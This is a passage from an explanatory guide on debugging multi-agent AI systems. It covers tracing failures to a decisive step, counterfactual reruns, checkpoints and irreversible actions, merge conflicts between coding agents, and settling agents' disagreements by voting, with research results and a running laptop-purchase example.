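Once a user knows that a result is wrong, they need to find where the failure began, which researchers call failure attribution. An error often becomes visible several steps after its cause, and repairing only the visible step leaves the cause in place. Agent-level attribution identifies the agent responsible. Step-level attribution also identifies where in the trace that agent went wrong, which is more useful for repairs because an agent such as an orchestrator may act many times in one job.

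### The decisive failure step

A trace can contain several mistakes, some of which make no difference to the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a mistake as decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed. The test leaves all earlier steps unchanged and lets later steps follow from the correction. If several mistakes pass, the earliest one counts as the decisive error.

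*Seeing the Whole Elephant* also considers what each agent was supposed to do. It defines the decisive failure step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and failure is not inevitable while an agent responsible for catching the mistake has yet to act. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, the decisive step is the verifier's, and the error counts against the verifier.

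In the laptop case, the orchestrator dropped the tax note in step 3, the analyst compared the prices in step 4 and the reviewer approved the comparison in step 5. The decisive step depends on the reviewer's brief:

| | Narrow brief | Full brief |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reviewer's assignment | Check the arithmetic in the spreadsheet | Open both quotes and confirm that each price includes tax |
| What the reviewer did | Checked the arithmetic | Checked the arithmetic |
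| Last assigned chance to keep or restore the tax | Step 3 | Step 5 |
| Decisive failure step | Orchestrator's summary | Reviewer's approval |

The agents act identically in both columns. With the narrow brief, no agent after the orchestrator was responsible for checking for tax, so the summary made the failure inevitable. With the full brief, the team could still have recovered until the reviewer approved the comparison without opening the quotes.

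Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the summary is the decisive mistake in both columns, because it is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right vendor. Two careful experts could therefore label the same trace differently. With the full brief, the user should repair both steps, since the summary left out information and the reviewer did not follow its instructions.

### How often models name the right step

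Finding the decisive step by hand is slow. For the Who&When dataset, Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. This took the experts 84 hours, almost half an hour per run, and they were initially uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then tested whether language models could do the same task. They gave a model the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. On the longer logs from one carefully built team of agents, no method identified the correct step in more than 9% of runs.

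*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, from April 2026, repeated the exercise with 220 failures and much fuller traces. A model that could search the trace correctly identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of failures and the step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs, both figures were about 10 percentage points lower. The model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the figures were 59.1% and 26.1% with the full traces. A user who can tell the model that laptop X really costs 1,080 euros therefore has a better chance of finding the cause than one who only suspects an error.

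*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) questions whether each failure has a single correct answer about its cause. In the study, three experts independently reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one expert marked 56.1%. Some disagreements arose because the experts had different expectations about how to do the job. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

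In and colleagues argue that benchmarks that accept only one answer per failure reject reasonable answers and so make models look worse than they are. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps it named and compared the ranking with the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the carefully built team, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on automatically designed teams, where a random ranking scored 0.31.

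These scores are well above chance, but they do not show how much the older benchmarks understated the models. A ranking can earn partial credit, so a score of 0.44 does not mean the model was right 44% of the time. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked. If one expert marked two mistakes and another marked only the first, they disagreed about the second but may have agreed on where the failure began.

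Later experiments test the argument better. Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failures with a known cause. Its developers inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on the original collection and on 300 text runs from the new one. When GLM-5.2 read each log in one go, it correctly identified the faulty step in 17.9% of runs from the original collection and 69.7% of those from the new one. The new collection's clearer answers probably explain part of this gap, though inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

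Ambiguous labels cannot explain all the low scores. Deng and colleagues had GLM-5.2 first map which steps used which earlier results, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. This raised its accuracy at identifying the faulty step in the original collection from 17.9% to 52.7%, using the same labels. A better method could hardly have raised the score that much if the labels were mostly arbitrary. The method also correctly identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases in the original collection. In the new collection, it identified the agent in 85.4% of cases and the step in 80.3%. These October results are among the best of late 2026.

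Such figures may not carry over to a user's own agents. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small model to locate failures. It identified 63.3% of the steps correctly on test cases from the collection it had been trained on, but only 20.1% on Who&When, which it had not been trained on. Its predictions still helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5% when it was given them.

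The step a model identifies is therefore a good place to start reading. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labelled step in 71.7% of the original cases. In and colleagues recommend using models from different developers, because their mistakes differ more than those in repeated answers from one model. A user can then start with the steps that several models identify.

### Failures without a single decisive step

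Some failed runs may have no single decisive step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied a single agent that repaired software. They restarted it many times from different points in 47 failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded. In 17 runs, at least half of the drop in its chance of success happened at one point, while in the other 30 the drop was spread over several steps.

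The researchers also asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also marked a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs. A model asked to find a mistake may therefore mark one even when nothing went wrong, so a user should first confirm that the result is wrong.

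In simulations, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time, and it needed about 330 restarts per run, far more than an ordinary user could practically run. The study also covered only one agent working alone. With a team of agents, the user has more definite places to look, because each handoff can be checked, and in the laptop case one missing sentence explains the whole failure. But if a job went wrong through a series of vague briefs and small misunderstandings, the user may do better to rewrite the plan than to keep searching for a single cause.

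### Why the orchestrator is worth checking early

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (August 2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems. In each system, an orchestrator and several other agents search the web and write a report with citations. The study used 20 research questions and counted two kinds of error: claims that an agent's own inputs did not support, and missing or incomplete citations.

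| System | Orchestrator's error rate | Highest rate among other agents | Orchestrator's share of errors in final reports |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| AI-Q | 30.9% | 70.8% (researcher) | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 16.8% | 61.6% (reporter) | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 92.5% | 50.0% (researcher) | 100% |

In all three systems, most errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator, even though in AI-Q and MS-Agent it made mistakes much less often than some other agents. The orchestrator puts the final text together, so its mistakes go straight to the reader, while many of the other agents' mistakes never reach the report. An agent's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it does.

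These shares also depend on how the researchers assigned errors. They worked backwards from a faulty sentence in the report and stopped at the first agent whose output did not follow from its inputs. If a researcher agent supplied a claim without a source and the orchestrator repeated it, they blamed the orchestrator for using an unsupported claim. If they had looked for the earliest mistake, they could have blamed the researcher agent instead. The software that did the judging agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

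Most of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent concerned citations. In TrajectoryKit, which ran a small model in every role, 95% of the errors in final reports were unsupported claims. A missing citation is usually less serious than an invented figure, but missing citations make invented figures harder to find.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two simple repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. They replaced the researcher agents' notes with excerpts from the original sources and, separately, told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each repair raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about 5 percentage points, from 64.5% to almost 70%, without a noticeable loss of quality. These figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

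### Tracing a failure by hand

A user does not need special software to apply the same idea to a short trace. They can start from the wrong output, walk back through the handoffs and compare what each agent received with what it passed on. For the laptops, the comparison looks like this:

| Step | Received | Passed on | Finding |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 6, orchestrator | Approved comparison | Buy from X, €4,000 cheaper | Repeats the error |
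| 5, reviewer | Spreadsheet | No objection | Does not catch the error |
| 4, analyst | X €900, Y €1,000 | X €36,000, Y €40,000 | Repeats the error |
| 3, orchestrator | X €900, Y €1,000, X €1,080 with tax | X €900, Y €1,000 | Loses the tax |
| 2, terms agent | Vendors' conditions | X €1,080 with tax | Correct |
| 1, price agent | Vendors' quotes | X €900, Y €1,000 | Matches the quotes, tax not mentioned |

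The comparison distinguishes an agent that introduced an error from one that repeated it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives a similar example. A program correctly named Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Tracing the answer to the program's output would not have been enough, because the output was correct.

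Guo and colleagues tested whether a model finds more failures if it first checks how agents used the information they received. On four sets of failed runs, the checks added 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points to step accuracy compared with tracing the connections alone. On three of the sets, the model did at least as well when it checked only the handoffs that seemed to matter, which were 13% to 23% of the number in a full check. A user can probably also skip handoffs that have nothing to do with the wrong figure.

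After finding a likely cause, it helps to check one handoff further back. In *DataTrace* (2026), a test of agents that look for the origin of data errors, the older model GPT-4o mini usually searched in the right direction but stopped about one step too early. In the laptop case, a user who stopped at the analyst would find a comparison of unlike prices and might rewrite the analyst's brief, but the analyst would still receive a summary without the tax. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) point out in *EDGE* that a failed run can also contain several related errors, so finding one doesn't prove that the others are harmless.

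### Changing one step and running it again

Once the comparison has pointed to a step as the likely source of the failure, the user can test it by changing that step, keeping everything before it and rerunning the later agents. Researchers call this a counterfactual rerun because it shows what would have happened if that step had been different. In the laptop example, the user would add "X comes to €1,080 with tax" to the orchestrator's summary and rerun the analyst, the reviewer and the final recommendation. If the team now recommends vendor Y, the missing tax was enough to explain the failure.

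Outside information should stay the same during the test. If the price agent requests new quotes and X has lowered its price, the user cannot tell whether the correction or the new price affected the recommendation. Hou and colleagues avoid this by reusing the original results of all tool calls, so only the corrected step and the agents' later reasoning can differ.

A single success may also be luck, because the same agents can produce different results from one run to the next. If the unchanged team chose the right vendor half the time, a correction with no effect would still appear to work in half of all tests, and would succeed three times in a row 12.5% of the time (0.5³). The user should therefore also rerun the step a few times without the correction. If the orchestrator includes the tax in only some of those runs, the summary is unreliable, and the brief should explicitly require the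 tax.

Reruns help less with deciding which agent was responsible. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, they raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy by less than one point. In the laptop case, the user could leave the faulty summary alone, give the reviewer the full brief and rerun from step 5. If the reviewer then opens the quotes and raises an objection, this change also prevents the wrong purchase. The two successful reruns identify two possible repairs, but the user has to check the original assignments to see which agent failed in its duty.

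### AGDebugger and XAgen

AGDebugger, a research tool from Microsoft, lets a user change an old message between two agents, which most chat windows do not allow. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user can pause the agents, go through their messages one at a time, edit an earlier one and continue from there. The tool saves the agents' state before each message and keeps the original run next to the new one. A diagram shows where the two runs separate.

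The researchers tested AGDebugger on two web research tasks that a team of five agents had failed, with traces of 71 and 90 messages. Six people with experience of language models first looked for the errors, once with AGDebugger and once with a simpler version that could not edit messages. They described the errors equally well with both, but five of the six preferred the full tool. They read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before trying an edit.

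Eight other people then received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. All eight edited messages, 24 times in total, and 14 of those edits made an instruction more specific. Only two people succeeded, but the group rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5.

Both successful participants edited messages near the beginning of the run. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other gave them a simpler plan that began with sorting a table. Later edits may have less effect because the agents already have many messages that conflict with the change. Two successes are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the advice to correct an error at its source.

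Participants often could not tell whether an edit had worked, because a change in the agents' behaviour could appear several messages later or come from chance. Some edits failed because participants did not know an agent's limits. For example, the web agent could handle only one action per instruction, so a reasonable request to visit three websites did not work. No participants changed the agents' settings, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something they did not understand.

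Wang, Koh and colleagues developed XAgen for people with less technical knowledge, after interviewing 12 people who worked with multi-agent systems (*XAGEN*, 2025). One interviewee sometimes waited ten minutes for a run to finish just to check a correction. The tool turns a run's log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A language model evaluates each task's result against the task's goal and explains its assessment, and the flowchart shows how often each task has succeeded in past runs. Users can comment on a result, and the model then takes the comment into account. They can also rewrite an agent's instructions in the same window.

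Eight people tried to improve two teams of agents, one for web design and one for academic writing. They used both XAgen and a combination of raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best. Several said the judge helped them find the agent responsible, and some copied parts of its explanations into the agents' instructions. However, the researchers did not measure how quickly or accurately participants found errors. The judge could also mislead users who accept its explanations without checking them, particularly if it tends to report mistakes in good work.

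In the laptop purchase, XAgen's judge might have approved every task, because each agent met its own test of completion. The flowchart would still have shown the user where to open the orchestrator's inputs. AGDebugger would have been more useful after that, for adding the tax and seeing what changed.

### Repairing the run

Before correcting the error, the user should pause every agent that might act on the bad output. In the laptop case, stopping any order to vendor X matters most. Agents that do not depend on the summary, such as one comparing warranties for another purchase, can continue.

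The user then corrects the message or the brief. Correcting the summary fixes this purchase, but the orchestrator may leave out a similar note next time. Adding the tax requirement and the terms agent's report to the analyst's brief also protects later purchases. Some evidence suggests that a good diagnosis helps with future work. When Deng and colleagues passed their diagnoses to software that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the software's usual method.

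Next, the agents should return to a checkpoint, which is a saved state from before the error. The firm's checkpoint would be the state saved after the two workers' reports arrived and before the orchestrator wrote its summary. Returning to it removes the old price from the analyst's context. A correction sent to the analyst, such as "X actually costs €1,080", would leave the old price there, and it could reappear in the analyst's work.

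A checkpoint may not restore everything. For example, AGDebugger returns its web agent to the right page and scroll position but cannot restore programs running on the page or data on the website's server. After a reset, the user should check that the agents have the same files and quotes as before.

Finally, every step that used the bad output has to run again. For the laptops, these are the comparison, the review and the recommendation. The review has to be repeated even if its arithmetic was correct, because the approval applied to the old figures. The price agent's and terms agent's reports can stay. The user should also look for copies of the bad output outside the main sequence, such as a budget request that already contains the 36,000 euros. If the trace records which steps used which results, software can list most of these copies.

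Starting the whole job again is simpler, but it can throw away good work. In the software study by Shen and colleagues, restarting failed runs at points chosen from their measurements raised the estimated chance of success from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a model labelled as the first mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because this interrupted runs that would have succeeded. For a short job such as the laptop comparison, a complete restart wastes little work if the user corrects the brief first.

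### Actions that cannot be undone

Going back to a checkpoint changes what the agents know and which files they have, but it does not change what other people have received. Epperson and colleagues give the example of an email, which is nearly impossible to unsend. The firm's options would depend on how far the purchase had gone:

| Action already taken | Possible repair |
| :- | :- |
| Analyst saved the wrong total in the spreadsheet | Restore the earlier version |
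| Orchestrator sent the analyst a faulty summary | Return both agents to the checkpoint |
| Price agent asked a vendor for a quote | Send a correction, since the vendor has already seen the request |
| Orchestrator emailed the recommendation to the finance department | Send a correction and ask who has used the figures |
| Someone ordered 40 laptops from X | Cancel or return them, if X's conditions allow it |

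Epperson and colleagues recommend stricter limits and checks before an agent takes an action it cannot reverse. The firm's plan already does this by giving no agent permission to place orders.

Reruns can also repeat an outside action. An agent that returns to a checkpoint from before it sent an email has no record of sending it and may send it again. If the firm later allowed an agent to order laptops, a test rerun could buy another 40. The user should therefore block emails, payments and orders during reruns, or replace them with the recorded results of the first run.

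## When agents' changes collide

A joint result can also fail when each agent's work is correct but the pieces do not fit together. Two agents may edit the same passage, do the same task, claim the same resource or build on contradictory assumptions.

Suppose the firm lets both the price agent and the terms agent write to the laptop spreadsheet. Each opens the sheet while the price for vendor X is still blank. The terms agent enters 1,080 euros, and a minute later the price agent enters 900. The sheet keeps the 900, so the tax is missing again, and neither agent receives an error message. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a lost update, a term from database research. Agents are especially prone to this because a model may spend minutes reasoning between reading a file and changing it, and other agents can change the file several times in the meantime.

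### Conflicts of text and conflicts of meaning

Programmers often give each agent its own copy of the code and merge the copies later. Git compares both copies with their common starting point. If both agents changed the same lines, or one deleted a file that the other edited, Git reports a textual conflict and somebody has to resolve it. Git does not report conflicts of meaning, in which the changes are in different places and merge cleanly but the combined program does not work properly.

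Renaming a function is a simple example. A web shop's code has a function called `get_price`. Agent A renames it `get_net_price` and updates every existing call. Agent B, working from the original copy, adds an invoice page that calls `get_price`:

| | Agent A's copy | Agent B's copy | Merged version |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Name of the function | `get_net_price` | `get_price` | `get_net_price` |
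| Existing pages call | `get_net_price` | `get_price` | `get_net_price` |
| New invoice page calls | No such page | `get_price` | `get_price` |
| Tests | Pass | Pass | Invoice page fails |

Git reports no conflict, because A never edited the invoice page and B never edited the function. Both agents can truthfully say that their work passed its tests. The fix changes only one word, but whoever makes it has to know about both changes.

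At least this program stops with an error. If A had kept the name and made the function return the price with tax, the invoice page would still run, add the tax a second time and overcharge the customer.

Xia, Wu and Park deliberately created such collisions in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026), using 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework. A script renamed a function, added a required input or changed the type of its result, while an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote code for the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received an accurate description of the finished change, 89 of 108 runs recovered.

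The same researchers found almost no such failures when they had agents redo 417 pairs of related changes from the history of Django, a real project. Only one of 834 runs failed in combination. Developers had already reviewed the original changes and may have made them compatible. The constructed tests show how these failures happen, but nobody yet knows how common they are before review.

### How often changes conflict

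Textual conflicts are easier to count because software can replay a merge. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they join a project) from five coding agents. Of these, 79% were open at the same time as another agent's. The researchers tried to merge one such pair from each of 747 projects and were able to test 716 pairs. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same product and 41.7% of pairs from different products.

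This does not show that mixing products causes conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), a follow-up from October, compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 projects. The gap narrowed to 28% versus 43%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The follow-up also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two pull requests changed none of the same files. The agents had started from different versions of the project, so merging their copies also brought in older changes. Comparing lists of the files each agent changed would therefore have missed nearly half of the conflicts. A trial merge typically took 0.02 seconds, so software can test every pair.

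Duplicated work may not cause a textual conflict. Among 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, about 80% shared no files. The user or the orchestrator has to compare agents' tasks as well as their files to notice that two agents have done the same job.

Larger changes conflict more often. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested 107,026 agent pull requests against the main version of each project, and 27.7% conflicted. The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines and nearly 30% for changes of around 25 lines. The collection contains only pull requests that nobody had merged, so the rate for all agents' changes may well be lower.

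### Pairs of coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can avoid collisions by talking to each other. In each of 652 tasks, two agents added different features to separate copies of the same program and could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded if the merged program passed the tests for both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The researchers chose features that were likely to overlap, so ordinary work should cause fewer collisions.

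Messages between agents reduced textual conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents used up to 20% of their steps to communicate, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. One pair agreed on exact line numbers but never discussed which values the code should use. The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and found that in 42% of them, the main cause was that an agent had received its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's changes would not be there.

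Later results suggest that better organisation can prevent much of this loss. *Relic* (2026) reports results for three setups on 47 of the tasks, all using Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent completed 26 tasks, an ordinary pair of agents completed 13, and a pair using the Relic system completed 28. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that the Relic pair was better than the single agent.

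Agents can also cooperate too closely. In a May rerun with GPT-5.5, CooperBench (2026) found that agents with access to each other's code often copied it and ended up with identical versions containing only one of the two features. Identical versions merge without conflicts, so a user who checked only for conflicts would not notice that a feature was missing.

Adding more agents lowered success rates. In Khatua and colleagues' small test of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four. This steep decline may partly reflect the older models used. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which uses simulated physical tasks, average success fell only from 49% to 43%, and the success rates of strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol stayed fairly steady.

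### Remedies and their costs

Separate working copies prevent agents from overwriting each other's changes while they work. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) compared separate copies with a shared workspace in which each agent was told to stay within its own files. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote code to reproduce research papers. Teams of agents scored 63.3% with separate copies and 55.5% in the shared workspace, while a single agent scored 57.2%. The team with separate copies cost about twice as much as the single agent and took 15% longer.

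File ownership worked better when the job had a clear structure. On software libraries with existing files and tests, the shared workspace scored 56.1%, compared with 53.1% for a single agent and 59.1% for separate copies. Ownership alone can't prevent conflicts of meaning, since the agents in the renaming example conflicted even though they edited different files.

A lock lets only one agent at a time use a file or other resource. The software company Cursor tried locks with a shared task list. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Locks also do not stop an agent from repeating finished work. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, simulated 32 agents with simple scripts instead of language models. Without coordination, 78% of completed tasks were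 repeats. Locks reduced this to 64%, and adding a shared record of finished tasks reduced it to zero.

Sequencing, or letting one agent finish before the next starts, avoids most collisions but gives up the time saved by working in parallel. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 projects with recorded working times. Making every change in turn removed all overlaps between files but typically made the job take 167% longer. Delaying only the changes that seemed likely to overlap removed 92% of the overlaps and added 65% to the time.

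In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these remedies on ten pairs of tasks designed to collide. Half were simulated office tasks, such as calendar and email work, and half were repairs to computer systems. Without coordination, the agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash got only 13% of runs right. Locks saved almost no time over sequencing because agents often waited for each other. The researchers' own system tells an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent then repairs only the affected work. It was 1.4 times as fast as sequencing, used 15% more tokens and was correct about 5% less often. In those failures, the agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

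A merging agent combines the agents' changes. In CooperBench's rerun, a lead agent resolved most textual conflicts, but 87% of the remaining failures were partial or broken combinations. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor removed its merging agent because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Its workers now resolve conflicts themselves. When a worker replaces another agent's change, it may have information only about the purpose of its own.

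Always keeping the newest version is an unreliable way to resolve conflicting changes. Subramanian and colleagues compared conflicting passages with the versions that projects eventually adopted. The later change matched the final text in 50% of passages and the earlier one in 28%. About a quarter of the passages needed text that was neither one of the two versions nor a simple combination of them.

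Tests on the combined result can catch conflicts of meaning, but only if they cover the behaviour that changed. The same tests should also run on each change alone. Xia and colleagues at first ran only each change's own tests on it but ran both sets on the combination, so many existing errors looked like collisions. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, work slowed sharply and many agents tried to fix the same problem. It now accepts a small, steady number of errors and recommends a final repair pass before release.

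Whichever remedy the agents use, the user needs to know what overlapped, which version won and what the agents discarded:

| Remedy | What the user must be told |
| :- | :- |
| Separate copies | Which changes overlapped, whose version is in the result and where the other version is |
| File ownership | Which agent needed a change in another agent's file, and whether the owner made it |
| Locks | Who is waiting for whom, and what work was cancelled to end a standstill |
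| Sequencing | The order, the delay, and whether each agent started from the latest version or replaced earlier work |
| Merging agent | Each overlap, the version it chose or wrote, and everything it left out |
| Tests on the combined result | Which tests fail only in combination, which change the repair kept or removed, and what no test covers |

### Choosing without negotiating

Agents can sometimes settle a collision without sending more messages. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested this with simulated robots on a 20-by-20 grid. Two to six robots each had to reach a different goal, and the job was finished when the last one arrived. Every robot knew the full map and all the distances. Each robot ranked the goals and shared its ranking with the others once.

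Suppose robots 1 and 2 both try to claim goal G while goal H is also free. Robot 1 is 3 steps from G and 5 from H, and robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The job takes 8 steps if robot 1 goes to G and robot 2 to H, but only 5 if they swap. Each robot separately queries its own copy of the same language model about which robot should take G. If the answers differ, both robots wait one step and try again. If the answers still differ, the robots wait another step and a random draw decides.

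The researchers ran seven small open-weight models 500 times each, which produced 8,511 conflicts. They also repeated every run with a fixed rule that always favoured the robot with the lowest number:

| Model | Agreed in first round | Needed a random draw | Average steps, fixed rule | Average steps, agents' choice |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
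| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.6% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 9.3% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

Five of the seven models agreed in the first round in more than 90% of conflicts. The two Llama models needed far more random draws. In the example with G and H, a draw would lead to an average of 8.5 steps, including two of waiting, compared with 5 for a good agreement and 8 under the fixed rule. The experiment did not separately measure how much time the draws added, but even with them, all seven models finished sooner on average than under the fixed rule. The two Llama models were still slower than a simple method that sent robots to nearby goals without a language model, which averaged 16.11 steps.

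The experiment shows that copies of one model can often make the same sensible choice if they have the same facts and a clear measure of success. This could apply to two office agents that need the same meeting room, if both know the attendance and the other free rooms. The experiment provides little evidence about cases like the laptop prices or the renamed function, where the agents had different information and neither knew that a conflict existed. Office work also rarely has a single number that shows which choice is better, and agents on different models might agree less often.

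### When the user must see a collision

Agents may settle a collision on their own if the user can restore every earlier version, the result keeps all finished work except exact duplicates, and it still meets every condition of the original request. If any of these conditions fails or is uncertain, the user must see the collision before other agents build on the result. If the collision involves an action that nobody can undo, the user must see the collision before the action happens. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues similarly hold back emails and payments until all agents earlier in the order have finished.

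| Collision in the laptop purchase | Reversible? | Work lost? | Intent changed? | Who settles it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Two agents need the same vendor login | Yes | No | No | Agents |
| Two agents save identical copies of a quote | Yes | Only a duplicate | No | Agents, with an entry in the log |
| €900 overwrites €1,080 | Yes, if the sheet keeps old versions | Yes, the tax | Yes, the firm needs the price with tax | User |
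| Two agents with permission to buy are each about to order 40 laptops | Perhaps not | No | Yes, the firm needs only 40 | User, before either order |

Software, rather than the orchestrator, should compare the versions before and after the merge and show the user any missing content. For the spreadsheet, the message could read: "Two agents changed vendor X's price. The sheet now shows €900 but no longer shows the price with tax, €1,080. Open both versions."

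## When agents disagree about facts, advice or instructions

When two agents edit the same file, software can compare the versions. Other disagreements exist only in what the agents report or recommend, and an orchestrator can settle them before the user hears of them. The right way to settle a disagreement depends on what it is about:

| Disagreement about | Example from the laptop purchase | What settles it |
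| :- | :- | :- |
| A fact | Does vendor X's price include tax? | Checking the quote |
| A forecast or estimate | How likely is X to deliver within six weeks? | Pooling independent estimates |
| What the user should prefer | Is a longer warranty worth €30 more per laptop? | Asking the user |
| Whose instruction counts | The user wants the cheapest laptop, but the firm's rules require an approved vendor | A stated order of authority |

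Checking the quote would be a quicker and more reliable way to find out whether X's price includes tax than having five agents vote on it. The agents can't learn from any document how much the firm values the warranty, so someone would still have to ask the firm, even if the agents all agreed.

Some disagreements disappear once somebody states the question precisely. In the laptop case, the firm needs to know what it would pay for a laptop from X, including tax, so the correct answer is the terms agent's 1,080 euros rather than the price agent's 900 euros.

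### Voting and pooled estimates

In a vote, each agent answers the same question without seeing the others' answers, and software picks the most common answer. For estimates, it takes the average or the middle value. If three agents put the chance of on-time delivery at 60%, 70% and 80%, the pooled estimate is 70%.

Voting helps because independent agents seldom make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

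majority right = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 34.3% + 44.1% ≈ 78%

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and always err together, their majority is also right only 70% of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from three language models, gives the general formula for this case and for independent errors. In its model, the majority is most accurate when errors are independent, and its accuracy falls steadily to that of a single agent as the errors become more alike.

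The 78% is an average of two different situations. Three independent agents all agree 37% of the time, and when they do, they are right 93% of the time. Otherwise the vote is two to one, and the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent. A user who sees only the winning answer cannot tell whether the vote was unanimous or split.

A split vote can occur even when nothing has gone wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost certain to be right.

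Real models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer 1,000 language-reasoning questions from each of three collections. The reference answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. On the main collection, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which allows an estimate of how many independent votes the panel was worth:

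effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected to happen less than once. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. The best single model roughly matched the panel on the main collection and beat it by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points on the other two.

Voting can still help, because a user seldom knows in advance which model will be best. On the main collection, the panel's 72.0% was about 4.5 points above the average of its members. People disagreed about many of the questions, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable. But the same pattern appears on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right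 on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

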